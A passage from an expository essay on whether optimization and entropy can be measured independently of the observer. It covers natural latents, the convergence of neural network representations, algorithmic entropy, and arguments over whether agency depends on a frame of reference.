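where C is the same for every system. The first proof had C = 1,771, and later versions in the discussion brought it down to 96. The smallest possible value is at least 1.948. Another contributor proved a version for more than two observables, in which the bound depends on how many there are.

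For now, the guarantee is too weak to be useful for the coin with an unknown bias. The exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, because each half would add about half a bit to what the other reveals about the bias. The theorem therefore guarantees a partition with a total error of at most 96 bits, but putting everything in a single cell already gives an error of 3.9 bits, and the ten ranges in the table give 1.4.

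A stricter version of the conjecture is false. It required the partition to mediate at least as well as the stochastic latent, with a redundancy error at most a constant factor larger. The AI model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample based on the coin flip and its unreliable copy. In the counterexample, a latent reveals the first flip 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. It explains 1% of the shared information and has a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A partition can't reveal the flip at random 1% of the time, and any partition with more than one cell has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about 100 times as much. Making the latent blank more often increases this ratio without limit.

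### Goals that a natural latent leaves out

If we measure optimization on the partition that a natural latent defines, the result depends on how we divided the system into parts. This is true, for example, of the robot that tidies up books or clothes but leaves a flooded room as it is.

If X₁ is the state of the room at the start and X₂ is its state an hour later, the exact natural latent is whether the room is flooded. This can be determined from either state, and if the room isn't flooded, it will certainly be tidy at the end, so its initial state gives no further information about its final state. This is the same two-cell partition that had the highest causal scores, and it hides the robot's work in the same way.

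We can instead divide the room by area. If any mess covers the whole floor, a single patch is enough to tell whether the floor has books, clothes, water or nothing on it. The natural latent between patches therefore has four cells, one of which is "tidy". On this partition both measures register the robot's work, although neither the room nor the goal has changed.

A goal about microscopic detail can be undetectable under both kinds of partition. Suppose the owner of a box of gas wants 100 particular molecules in the left half, and a machine traps them there without changing the energy, the number of molecules or the volume. If each molecule were otherwise equally likely to be on either side, the machine's true score would be 100 bits. The partition by energy, number and volume puts success and failure in the same cell, so an observer who uses it can't confirm any of those bits.

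Copying can make a detail part of a natural abstraction. The genetic sequence of the last surviving tree carries almost no information about anything far away, so a natural latent over large regions would leave it out. In a forest of closely related trees, much of each tree's sequence can be inferred from any other tree, so the latent would include what they share. A breeder who produced a single remarkable seedling would therefore have no measured optimization on this partition until the seedling had many descendants.

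A partial answer from the hypothesis is that people mostly want things like apples and music, not particular arrangements of molecules. If their goals are about natural abstractions, their targets are made up of whole natural cells. The target-size measure then gives the right answer on the natural partition, but it does the same on any other correctly weighted partition that keeps the target separate, so naturalness adds nothing to this measure. Naturalness could matter more for the entropy-drop measure, which can still give different values on partitions that keep the target separate.

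### The parts, the data and the tolerance

Chan and colleagues' most important objection here is that the definition depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both to the left of a certain point or both to the right. Physicists describe such a pair either by the two positions or by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. In the first description, either position reveals the side, so the side is a natural latent. In the second, the centre of mass reveals the side but the distance doesn't, so neither variable repeats information from the other.

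Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of several distant patches of space. In his view, how we describe each patch on its own doesn't matter, because mediation and redundancy depend only on the information in each part. The critics still considered a centre of mass and distances from it a perfectly reasonable way to describe many particles, and noted that many small local changes of variable can combine into one that involves the whole system.

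Locality rules out many strange divisions, but it doesn't settle the choice for the robot's room, where dividing by time and dividing by area are both local. A commenter on an earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, raised a related worry that if we need our own concepts to decide what the parts are, we may just get those concepts back.

The second choice is the data. The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observations, so it doesn't apply to Jaynes's two experimenters, who observe different things. In well-mixed argon, every chunk contains nearly the same proportion of A1 and A2. That proportion is part of the natural latent between chunks for the later experimenter, but it is absent from the early experimenter's data, so the early experimenter couldn't find it however carefully they applied the mediation and redundancy conditions.

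The natural latent also depends on how precisely we observe the system. If X₁ and X₂ are the exact microstates of an isolated gas at two times, each determines the other, so the natural latent is the entire microstate, and energy alone mediates poorly between them. To get energy, number and volume as the natural latent, we have to blur the observations first, which is already a coarse-graining. But the result should hardly depend on how we blur them, provided that we wait long enough between observations for chaos to make the other details unpredictable.

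The third choice is how much error to accept, which is related to the distance we observe from. A nearby observer can determine a spinning gear's rotational speed from any small patch of it, but noise removes every trace of that information by the time we reach another galaxy. Chan and colleagues objected that the early theorems concerned only infinite distances, while people use abstractions at moderate ones. Wentworth agreed. The 2025 theorem gives explicit bounds for finite systems, but it doesn't determine which distance or error is right.

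In 2026, a critic of the hypothesis argued that the gas itself doesn't have a single natural description. Physicists have to divide phase space into cells before they can count microstates, and Boltzmann's entropy depends on the cells they choose. "Temperature" also describes both a gas of molecules and a gas of photons, though their constituents are very different. Different theories suit different scales and don't always connect smoothly. Where light comes to a focus, for instance, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, but real light forms fringes, which are visible only if the wavelength is neither too large nor too small.

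The point about cells is the weakest of these, since changing their size hardly affects the entropy of a mole of gas. The fact that different materials can share a temperature is not a problem either, because a natural latent only has to relate the parts of one system. The point about scale is stronger because it gives a reason to expect several natural partitions of the same object. Two observers who work at different scales may each find a partition that the other never needs.

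### Do trained networks converge?

Researchers can test the claim about minds on artificial neural networks by training many of them and comparing their internal representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite both this work and children's ability to learn new words from a handful of examples as evidence that concepts converge in practice.

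Earlier results were mixed. Chan and colleagues' survey notes that image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But a 2015 comparison found some features in only one network. In a 2023 study, networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups learned different representations, in different orders, even with the same architecture and sequence of training data.

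Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang explain a 2025 proof that representations can agree perfectly across deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. If two of these networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of making small corrections from random samples of data, every pair of layers ends up with the same representation, apart from a rotation. This holds even if the networks have different widths and depths and train on different data.

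Ziyin and Chuang also point out that most of the solutions with the lowest possible error don't have this property. Accurate prediction alone therefore doesn't force these networks to agree, and the training method selects the shared solution. This weakens the inference from convergence to the structure of the world, since a mind that learned differently might settle on one of the other solutions. The proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can break down.

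In belief-state experiments, Riechers and colleagues (2025) and Balcells and colleagues (2026) found agreement between more realistic networks. But all the networks in each comparison were given the same kind of symbol sequence, so the experiments can't show whether learners with different data would agree.

The critic who questioned the gas example in 2026 makes a similar complaint about convergence in general. Vision models learn from photographs that people took, and language models learn from text that people wrote. In both cases, people chose subjects that interest them. If both kinds of model develop a concept of a car, the most likely reason is that people photograph cars and write about them. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and microphones the frequencies that human ears can hear. On this view, the networks are converging on the human-scale world as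 human instruments record it.

A defender can reply that this is a fault of narrow datasets, and that a model trained on satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and everything else would arrive at a single representation. The critic answers that even this collection would contain only what people chose to measure. That is true, but those choices don't explain the gas example. An alien with very different senses that observed the gas with imperfect precision would still find that collisions erase the details and preserve the energy.

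A more informative test would give two networks unlabeled recordings of the same physical system from instruments that respond to different things, such as a camera and a set of pressure sensors. If both networks represented the system's conserved quantities and little else, shared human data could not explain the similarity, though the experimenters would still have chosen the system, the instruments and the interval between readings.

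## Algorithmic entropy as a measure without macroscopic variables

Causal states, causal scores and natural latents are all attempts to find the right partition. In 1994 Péter Gács proposed an entropy that depends less on which partition we choose, because it adds the length of each cell's description to the logarithm of the cell's size. A finer partition has smaller cells, but describing one of them takes more bits.

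### The shortest program for a state

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and stop. A million zeros have a low K because a short loop prints them. The first million binary digits of π look irregular, but their K is also low because a short program can calculate them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a K of about a million. Fewer than one in 2ᵐ strings of any given length can be printed by a program more than m bits shorter than the string, because there are so few short programs.

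To apply K to a physical system, we write its state as a string, such as a list of every particle's position and momentum to some number of decimal places. Charles Bennett proposed in 1982 that K is the entropy of that individual state. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, also used the shortest program that reproduces a microstate "up to the assumed resolution", which requires no probabilities. For a system that someone has measured, Zurek added the Shannon entropy that remains once the result is known. Gács replaced the measurement with a fixed partition, so that the remaining uncertainty is the logarithm of the cell's size:

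S(x) = K(x) + log₂ (size of cell x)

*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2025) builds a version of thermodynamics on this definition. The definition resembles observational entropy, in which a cell of probability p and size V contributes −log₂ p + log₂ V, but the length of a program replaces −log₂ p, so it needs no probability.

For the macrostates of ordinary thermodynamics, K is negligible compared with the size term. Writing down a hundred macroscopic variables to a dozen significant figures takes a few thousand bits, while the size term for a mole of argon exceeds 10²⁵ bits. S is therefore practically equal to Boltzmann's entropy.

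### Splitting a cell

Suppose 1,000 coins lie in a row, and a single cell contains all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements. A few bits describe the cell, so S is about 1,000 bits. If we then record the first 100 coins, the cell splits into 2¹⁰⁰ equal parts, and the size term falls by 100 bits. For most parts, K rises by about 100 bits, because no program is much shorter than the list of results, so S stays at about 1,000 bits. For parts with a short description, such as "the first 100 coins are all heads", K barely rises, and S falls to about 900 bits.

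| What the partition records | Size term (bits) | S for a typical arrangement (bits) | S if the first 100 coins are heads and the rest typical (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 100 coins | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Every coin | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |

More generally, let a rule R split a cell C into 2ᵏ equal parts. A program can name any part by giving C, the rule and an index of k bits. In the other direction, anyone who has a part and the rule can recover C, so a program for the part can't be much shorter than one for C together with the index. Few indices have descriptions much shorter than k bits. Up to a small constant, therefore,

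S(part) ≤ S(C) + K(R), for every part

S(part) ≥ S(C) − K(R) − m, for all but about one part in 2ᵐ

Epstein (2023), in *Uniform Tests and Algorithmic Thermodynamic Entropy*, proves bounds of the same form for continuous spaces, updating a theorem by Gács. Epstein compares the entropy of a cell with the fine-grained entropy of the exact microstate, which is defined without cells. For most microstates, the two differ by little more than the length of the shortest description of the whole partition. Two partitions with short descriptions can therefore give substantially different entropies only for rare microstates.

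The correction for the partition's own description also prevents someone from making S artificially small by tailoring the partition to the state. Putting the system's exact present state in a cell of its own, labeled "1", would make both terms of S almost zero, but describing this partition takes about as many bits as describing the state.

Gács made a modest claim for algorithmic entropy. *The Boltzmann Entropy and Randomness Tests* (2026), posted under the title of Gács's 1994 paper, describes it as "a slight correction" to Boltzmann's entropy, with "less partition-dependence". Some dependence remains because different partitions still give different values for some rare microstates, including those that strong optimizers produce.

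In Jaynes's argon example, the two experimenters can disagree by 96 bits about a gas of 100 atoms. Suppose a box contains 50 atoms of A1 and 50 of A2, with 50 atoms on each side. The early experimenter can't tell the two kinds apart, so all of the roughly 10²⁹ arrangements fall in one cell, and the gas is assigned 96 bits whether or not it is sorted. The later experimenter assigns about 94 bits to the mixed gas and almost none to the sorted gas. Adding K changes each figure by only a few bits. The bounds allow the large difference for the sorted gas because only two of the 10²⁹ arrangements are fully sorted.

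Ebtekar and Hutter avoid the problem by using very small cells for everything except large reservoirs of heat or work. Each cell specifies every particle's position and momentum to a high but finite precision. All cells have the same size, so S is just K plus a constant. If x is one of the cells in some larger set B, then up to a small constant

K(x) ≤ K(B) + log₂ |B|

where |B| is the number of cells in B. Ebtekar's *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) calls the right-hand side a two-part code, which first names a macrostate and then gives the position of x within it. Every macrostate that contains x gives an upper limit on the entropy, and the shortest program does at least as well as the best of them.

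For example, 100 different books can stand on a shelf in 100! orders, so someone who notices no pattern needs about 525 bits to specify the order. Someone who sees that the books are in alphabetical order needs only a few bits. Under the definitions in the early sections, both values are equally correct entropies, each for a different partition. For algorithmic entropy, however, 525 bits is only an upper limit, and the second person has found a lower one.

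Algorithmic entropy removes the need to choose macroscopic variables in advance, but someone still has to decide which microscopic variables a complete description contains. If the cells record each argon atom's position but not its kind, no program can use the difference between A1 and A2, and sorted argon keeps its 96 bits.

### Why algorithmic entropy seldom falls

Ebtekar and Hutter prove a second law for algorithmic entropy on any Markovian partition, using a result by Leonid Levin called randomness conservation. The proof is short when all cells have the same size and the law of motion has a short description. Write P(x→y) for the probability of moving from cell x to cell y, and K(x|y) for the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. Because the underlying motion preserves volume, the probabilities of arriving at y from all the cells add up to 1. Given y, a program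 can therefore identify x with a code whose length depends on the probability of the step:

K(x|y) ≤ log₂ [1/P(x→y)]

Describing x and then y takes essentially the same number of bits as describing y and then x, so K(x) + K(y|x) = K(y) + K(x|y). Combining the two gives

K(x) − K(y) ≤ log₂ [1/P(x→y)] − K(y|x)

A step from x to y that lowers K by at least m bits therefore has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ times 2^(−K(y|x)). Because the standard definition of K doesn't allow one program to be the beginning of another, the second factor sums to less than 1 over all possible y. The total probability of a fall of m bits or more is thus below 2⁻ᵐ, up to a constant factor.

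In the general version, let t be the time between two observations. With a probability above 1 − δ, entropy falls by no more than

K(t) + log₂ (1/δ)

plus a small constant. K(t) is in the bound because a system with a very long cycle can return to a simple state at a particular time, and specifying that time takes information. Any whole number of Planck times up to the age of the universe takes at most about 219 bits. Accepting a failure probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ adds another 1,000 bits. Together they come to about 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin, which no one could detect in a macroscopic object.

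Epstein proves that, from nearly any starting state, the fine-grained entropy of an isolated system must sometimes fall, and that the fraction of time it spends n bits or more below its starting value is at most about 2⁻ⁿ.

The size term is essential when cells differ in size. In one of Ebtekar and Hutter's examples, a system alternates between a "hub" cell and one of m other cells, chosen at random each time. The hub is m times as large as each of the others. If m is a million, K rises from almost zero to about 20 bits when the system leaves the hub, and drops back when it returns. The size term changes by the opposite amount, so S stays near 20 bits.

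If the motion from cell to cell is deterministic and reversible, K can hardly rise either. A program can compute the new state from the old state and the law, so K barely changes if the law is simple. A new deck of 52 cards looks disordered after five perfect riffle shuffles, but "a new deck after five perfect shuffles" describes it completely. Careless shuffles can bring K close to the 226 bits of a random order, because each one adds new random choices. Entropy can rise substantially only if the motion on the cells is random, even though the laws of classical mechanics are deterministic.

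### Reversible motion that looks random

Multibaker maps are simple models of how this can happen. Pierre Gaspard introduced one that imitates a random walk, and Bernhard Altaner and Jürgen Vollmer extended the idea to a wide range of Markov chains. In Ebtekar and Hutter's simplified version, a microstate consists of a visible cell and a row of hidden digits that is endless in both directions. Each step shifts the row by one place, then applies a fixed reversible rule to the visible cell and the newly arrived digit.

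Suppose the cells are 1,001 positions around a ring and each digit is 0 or 1. The rule moves a walker one place, clockwise if the digit is 1 and anticlockwise if it is 0, and leaves the digit unchanged. A walker that starts at position 0 with the digits 1, 1, 0, 1 ahead of it goes to positions 1, 2, 1 and 2. We can undo each step by looking at the digit it used, moving the walker the other way and shifting the row back. Two different microstates therefore never merge, so the full description loses no information.

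If the hidden digits start out as independent tosses of a fair coin, every step looks random to someone who sees only the walker, and the walker's past positions don't help predict the next step. The entropy of its position rises from almost zero to about 10 bits. The partition is Markovian only in the weak sense, as with the machine that displays a stored list of random bits, so the proof that entropy stays constant on strongly lumpable partitions doesn't apply.

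If we reverse the motion after four steps, the walker retraces its path to position 0 and the entropy falls. The second pulse in a spin echo has a similar effect. The digits the walker reads on the way back match the route it took, so they are no longer independent of its position. In this model, the difference between past and future comes from the starting condition, in which the digits contain no information about the walker.

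The maps prove that irreversible behaviour on cells is compatible with reversible laws, but not that the cells of a real gas behave this way. Ebtekar and Hutter say that characterizing when a partition is approximately Markovian remains an open problem, and that researchers usually take this property for granted. Some familiar partitions don't meet this condition. For example, a computer's next state can't be predicted from its temperature and pressure, so each state of its memory needs its own cell. Entropy hardly changes over time when it is measured on exact microstates, so the second law requires an intermediate partition with the right dynamics. However, splitting a cell makes little difference to the entropy of most states.

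### Knowledge as part of the physical state

Daniel C argues that, under algorithmic entropy, a system's capacity to optimize is a property of its physical state, regardless of what anyone else believes about that state. For Maxwell's demon, that capacity is its free memory. If a 1,000-bit memory contains the first 1,000 binary digits of π, the demon can replace them with a short program and recover most of the space, but if the digits are random, it can't recover any.

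Shannon entropy seems to give a different answer. If the memory contains random digits and a bystander copies them into a notebook, the memory's entropy for the bystander drops from 1,000 bits to zero, as if reading the memory had given the demon more free space in it.

Daniel C replies that beliefs are physically stored too. The memory's K is 1,000 bits before and after the copying. What has changed is the notebook, which now shares 1,000 bits with the memory:

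I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

The bystander can use those shared bits to clear the memory reversibly, so the extra capacity is real, but it belongs to the memory and the notebook together. The pair had 1,000 blank bits in the notebook before the copying and has 1,000 in the memory after the clearing, so it gains none overall.

This account also distinguishes knowledge from confidence. A bystander who is certain of the wrong 1,000 digits assigns the memory zero Shannon entropy, but a notebook of digits unrelated to the memory's contents can't help anyone clear it. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's example of hot water that is "cold" to someone who knows the state of every molecule. That knowledge must be stored somewhere, and the K of the water and the store together is at least the K of the water alone.

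Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate the same problem as Goldstein and colleagues' heater example, using a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Shannon entropy implies that about half a charge's worth of work is available, which is wrong whether or not the robot drained the battery. K takes the value for the battery's actual state, without anyone having to measure the charge.

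In reply to the objection that someone's ignorance can't make ice melt, Altair suggested that an ice cube has a lower K than the same amount of liquid water. The molecules in ice sit close to the points of a regular lattice, which a short program can generate, while those in liquid water need more individual description. The heat needed to melt ice implies a difference of about 3.8 bits per molecule. On a Markovian partition, an ice cube in a warm room moves towards states with longer descriptions whether or not anyone observes it.

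### Optimization as a fall in K

Altair also suggested that a system is being objectively optimized if the K of its state is falling, but noted that the mathematics was unfinished. The idea fits some examples well. When an organism copies its genome over random material, K falls, because a program that prints the same sequence twice is only slightly longer than one that prints it once.

Ebtekar and Hutter model such an organism as an "information engine" with a 120-bit memory, most of which is blank. The engine swaps 72 blank bits for random data in its surroundings and writes a genome in the cleared space. It then exchanges the random data for a patterned string, here "YummyAlphabetSoup", and compresses the string to regain its blank space. Every step is reversible. The engine's fuel is the difference between a string's length and its K, so the model gives "capacity to optimize" a precise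 meaning.

A fall in K doesn't show whether the system reached a favoured state. When a pond freezes, K falls by about 2 × 10²⁴ bits per mole of water, regardless of whether anyone prefers ice.

The converse holds for targets that are easy to describe. Suppose that there are N equally likely cells and that a target T contains a share 2⁻ᵇ of them, so that reaching it scores b bits on the target-size measure. The inequality for sets of cells then gives, for every x in T,

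K(x) ≤ log₂ N − b + K(T)

Reaching the target therefore puts K at least b − K(T) bits below its maximum, up to a constant. If the target is 1,000 coins all showing heads, b is 1,000 and K(T) is only a few bits. If someone flips a coin 30 times and afterwards declares the random-looking sequence to be the goal, b is 30, but describing the goal also takes about 30 bits, so there is no evidence of optimization. Yudkowsky's rule about when to attribute a goal to a system also weighs b against the number of bits needed to describe the goal.

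The relation doesn't hold when the reference distribution isn't uniform. Suppose a casino wants a thoroughly mixed deck. Without a dealer, a new deck has one chance in 1,000 of getting mixed. A dealer who shuffles it scores about 10 bits on the target-size measure, yet K rises from a few bits to about 226. Using K to measure optimization therefore changes the reference distribution as well as dropping the target.

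### The reference computer

K depends on the computer that runs the programs. If one computer can imitate another by means of an interpreter, their values of K differ by at most the length of the longer of the two interpreters they need to imitate each other. Ebtekar and Hutter estimate the effect for interpreters that compress to 12 GiB, far larger than any practical one they know of. One bit is worth 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so the two computers would agree on the entropy of every system to within

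12 × 2³³ × 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K < 10⁻¹² J/K

An interpreter of about 10¹¹ bits is negligible for a glass of water, but it would far exceed every score for coins, books and cards. Even a realistic interpreter of a few thousand bits is longer than the 226-bit description of a shuffled deck. The estimate supports treating K as objective in thermodynamics, but not for optimization scores of 20 or 200 bits.

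Ebtekar and Hutter suggest that physics may limit the choice of computer. A computer with a microscopic control head has no room for large amounts of built-in data, so its designer couldn't make an arbitrary long string count as simple. They say they have not yet made this argument rigorous.

The shortest program is also impossible to find in general. Any program that prints x gives an upper limit on K(x), but no general method can establish a large lower limit for an individual string. If such a method existed, a short program could use it to search for a string with a provably high K and print it, which would contradict the proof. To show that a machine lowered K in a single run, we need a lower limit for the starting state. We can get one with high probability by setting that state with coin tosses, but then the measurement relies on a probability distribution again.

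Ebtekar and Hutter argue that a second law needs this limitation. If some other entropy had computable lower bounds, a short program could find a high-entropy state and print a copy of it. A machine could use the copy to erase the original reversibly, then run the program backwards to remove the copy. The entropy would have fallen by a large amount, with almost no increase elsewhere.

A drawback of K is that patterns lower it even when nobody can use them. If someone encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key, the result has a low K, because a short program containing the key can generate it. A demon could in principle reclaim almost all of that memory, but in practice one that has lost the key can't, so it has no more room to work with than a demon whose memory is full of random bits.

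## Whether any partition is independent of the observer

Algorithmic entropy is nearly independent of the observer, but it also counts patterns that no observer can use. Whether that is a fault depends on what independence from the observer means. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, argue that dividing concepts into objective and subjective is too coarse even for thermodynamics. They separate concepts that depend on knowledge from those that depend on relations or on someone's means of acting. For partitions, it helps to distinguish four senses of independence.

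### Four senses of independence

Human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so two mixtures of wavelengths that stimulate all three equally look the same, however much they differ physically. Colour vision therefore partitions light into cells. We can ask four things about this partition, or any other:

- Is there a good reason to prefer it to others, so that the choice is not arbitrary? There is for colour, because it predicts which paints people will accept as a match.
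- Do physical facts about some observer or agent fix it? They do, and even a colour-blind physicist can work out the cells from the receptors' responses.
- Do all observers of some kind agree on it? Most people sort light in nearly the same way.
- Does the system alone fix it? It doesn't, because bumblebees have different receptors and sort the same light differently.

If the system alone determines a partition, every well-informed observer can agree on it. But agreement doesn't show that the system alone determines the partition, since people might agree only because they have similar eyes.

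The proposals for choosing a partition support different senses of independence:

- For Jaynes's variables and Wallace's control-based entropy, physical facts about whoever acts on the system fix the partition.
- Everyone who records the same variables at the same intervals can agree on the causal states.
- Everyone who shares a target and a model of the dynamics can agree on the partition that results from refining the target.
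- Scores of causal strength give the same ranking to everyone who accepts the same score and the same list of microstates, although several partitions may tie.
- Observers who divide a system into the same parts and make the same predictions about them can agree on its natural latents, within the error they accept.
- Given a microscopic description, the system alone fixes Rosas and colleagues' lattice of closed levels, but not which level to use.
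- Once someone has listed the microscopic variables, the system alone almost fixes the algorithmic entropy of a large body, but the choice of reference computer can swamp a score of a few hundred bits.

### What a reversible law can fix

In any model, some partitions depend only on the system, including the finest partition and the one with a single cell. However, the entropy of an isolated, reversible system never changes under either partition, and a short argument shows that the same is true of every partition that the law of motion alone determines.

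Let T be a reversible law that sends each microstate x to T(x), and suppose that some rule selects a partition using only T. Now rename every microstate x as T(x). The renamed system obeys exactly the same law, because if x moves to y, then T(x) moves to T(y). The rule must therefore select the same partition as before, so

if C is a cell, T(C) is also a cell.

T(C) has the same size as C, and all the probability in C moves there. Neither term of the observational entropy can change.

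In the deck of eight cards, this renaming turns the neighbouring pairs {0,1} {2,3} {4,5} {6,7} into {0,2} {4,6} {1,3} {5,7}. One shuffle raised the entropy by one bit on the first partition and left it unchanged on the second, but the law of the shuffle gives no reason to prefer either. The neighbouring pairs are special only because their positions are next to each other, and adjacency is not part of the law.

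Wentworth's appeal to locality adds information of this kind, but someone still has to decide how close two things must be to count as neighbours. The argument also doesn't apply to open systems, such as a room with a thermostat, whose entropy can fall even on the finest partition. For those, someone has to decide where the system ends and how much detail the model includes.

### The argument that agency needs a frame

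Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, so it is closely related to optimization. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring agency requires choosing a reference frame. They use a definition with four conditions, drawn mostly from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), and argue that each condition requires a choice.

1. An agent has a boundary. When a person holds a stick, we can count the stick as part of the agent or part of the environment. For a learning algorithm that uses a neural network, we can include every layer or only the last few. Quantities such as the best policy can change with the boundary.
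2. An agent is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. Whether a causal model identifies a system as the source depends on which variables the model includes.
3. An agent has a goal. But any behaviour fits some goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so, and if every outcome earns a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal. We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to exclude goals like these.
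4. An agent adapts. If a fixed rule turns inputs into outputs, we can count every change of output as adaptation, or require the rule itself to change.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on all four conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that it also depends on the choices. They call the argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work.

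The condition about the source of action matters most for partitions, because choosing a list of variables puts microstates that agree on all of them in the same cell. Abel and colleagues take this point from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse on slippery ice can go left or right, and cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If an experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse learns this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

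Kenton and colleagues' algorithm uses experiments of this kind to label variables as decisions, goals or neither. The labels depend on which variables are in the model. If the model leaves out the mouse's choice of direction and includes only where the mouse ends up, the algorithm labels the position as the decision.

Coarse-graining can also change the number of agents. In an "actor-critic" system, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of this system has two agents and a coarser model has one, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. They add that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether the algorithm finds any agents.

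*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an example where the result depends on how the variables are labelled. The algorithm for finding agents requires separate "mechanism" variables, which represent the rules by which the other variables respond. If we write the mouse example without labelling any variables as mechanisms, the algorithm finds no agent, although the causal model is essentially the same. The paper treats this as a defect and proposes a measure that doesn't distinguish mechanisms from other variables. Some dependence on how the observer describes the system therefore comes from a particular method, and a better method can remove it.

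### From needing a frame to choosing one arbitrarily

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame "arbitrary", but their premises support only the weaker claim that there is often more than one plausible choice. Some choices may still be better than others, and the choice isn't arbitrary if a defensible principle can select among them. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles are defensible, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possibility.

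Using different frames can also lead to different answers that don't conflict, because the answers are about different systems. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat isn't an agent on their definition, because it wouldn't adapt if someone changed the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

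A result can be the same in every frame even if we have to choose a frame to calculate it. We need coordinates to calculate the distance between two towns on a map, but the distance is the same in every coordinate system. Similarly, we need to group states to calculate a target-size score, but every correctly weighted partition that keeps the target separate gives the same score.

A quantity can vary with the frame of reference and still be objective. A seated passenger on a train might have a velocity of zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track. Anyone who measures the passenger's velocity from beside the track will get 100 km/h, whatever they believe.

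Robertson and Prunkl (2023) argue in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* that quantities that vary between perspectives are less fundamental, but no less objective, than those that don't. In special relativity, for example, observers who move relative to each other measure different times between two events, but they all agree on the time in any given frame. Robertson and Prunkl are replying to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that quantities are more objective if they don't vary between perspectives. They extend their argument to entropies that depend on what someone can do to a gas.

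The analogy with velocity has limits. We can convert a passenger's velocity from one frame to the other by adding or subtracting the train's velocity, but we can't usually convert entropies this way. Robertson and Prunkl cite a result by Faist and Renner that lets us start with the description of someone who can distinguish two gases and recover the description of someone who can't. In Jaynes's argon example, however, the early experimenter's description is the same whether the argon is sorted or mixed, so nobody can recover the later experimenter's entropy from it.

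The choice of partition is less arbitrary than the choice of reference frame. The basic laws of physics take the same form in every frame that moves at a constant velocity, but only some partitions let us predict future cells from the present one, which gives us a reason to prefer them.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because, they argue, it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". The example of velocity answers part of this objection, because a train's motion relative to a track is not a matter of perspective. Kagan and colleagues also offer an alternative that sorts systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the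 system's own activity changes the rules, and they consider this necessary for agency.

This classification depends on a frame too. Suppose a neural network has adjustable weights w, and training changes them:

output = f(input, w)

new w = g(input, w)

The network is in Class III if its weights are part of the rule, because the rule then changes, and in Class II if they are part of its memory, because f and g then never change. There is a similar ambiguity in Kagan and colleagues' examples, which put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is another name for on/off control. A thermostat that switches on at 19°C and off at 21°C has a memory if we include the position of its switch in the description.

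*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) explains how a system could start an action by itself, but states that this requires a prior distinction between the system and its environment.

### Macrostates as correlations

In *The Road to Maxwell's Demon* (2012), Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker argue that macrostates are relative to an observer but still objective. On their account, macrostates are the sets of a system's microstates that a physical interaction correlates with sets of the observer's microstates. For example, each mercury level in a thermometer corresponds to many arrangements of the mercury atoms and to many microstates of the gas being measured. The observer's beliefs make no difference, and the observer can be an instrument.

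*How macrostates come about?* (Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó, 2017) precisely defines macrostates in terms of the interaction between an observer and a system. It takes every combination of observer microstate and system microstate that the interaction allows, and links two combinations if they share the same observer microstate or the same system microstate. Each combination is grouped with all the others it can reach through these links. The system microstates in each group form a macrostate.

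We can test the account with two observers who use different sensors. Suppose a store has three equally likely microstates, cold, mild and hot, and a cooling unit always makes it cold. One observer has a heat alarm that rings only when the store is hot, and the other has a frost alarm that rings only when it is cold. One of Gömöri and colleagues' examples has the same structure, with two observers whose partitions differ and have nothing in common but the single cell.

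| Sensor | Cells | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Fall (bits) | Target-size score for "cold" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat alarm | {cold, mild} {hot} | 1.58 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 to infinite |
| Frost alarm | {cold} {mild, hot} | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Both | {cold} {mild} {hot} | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

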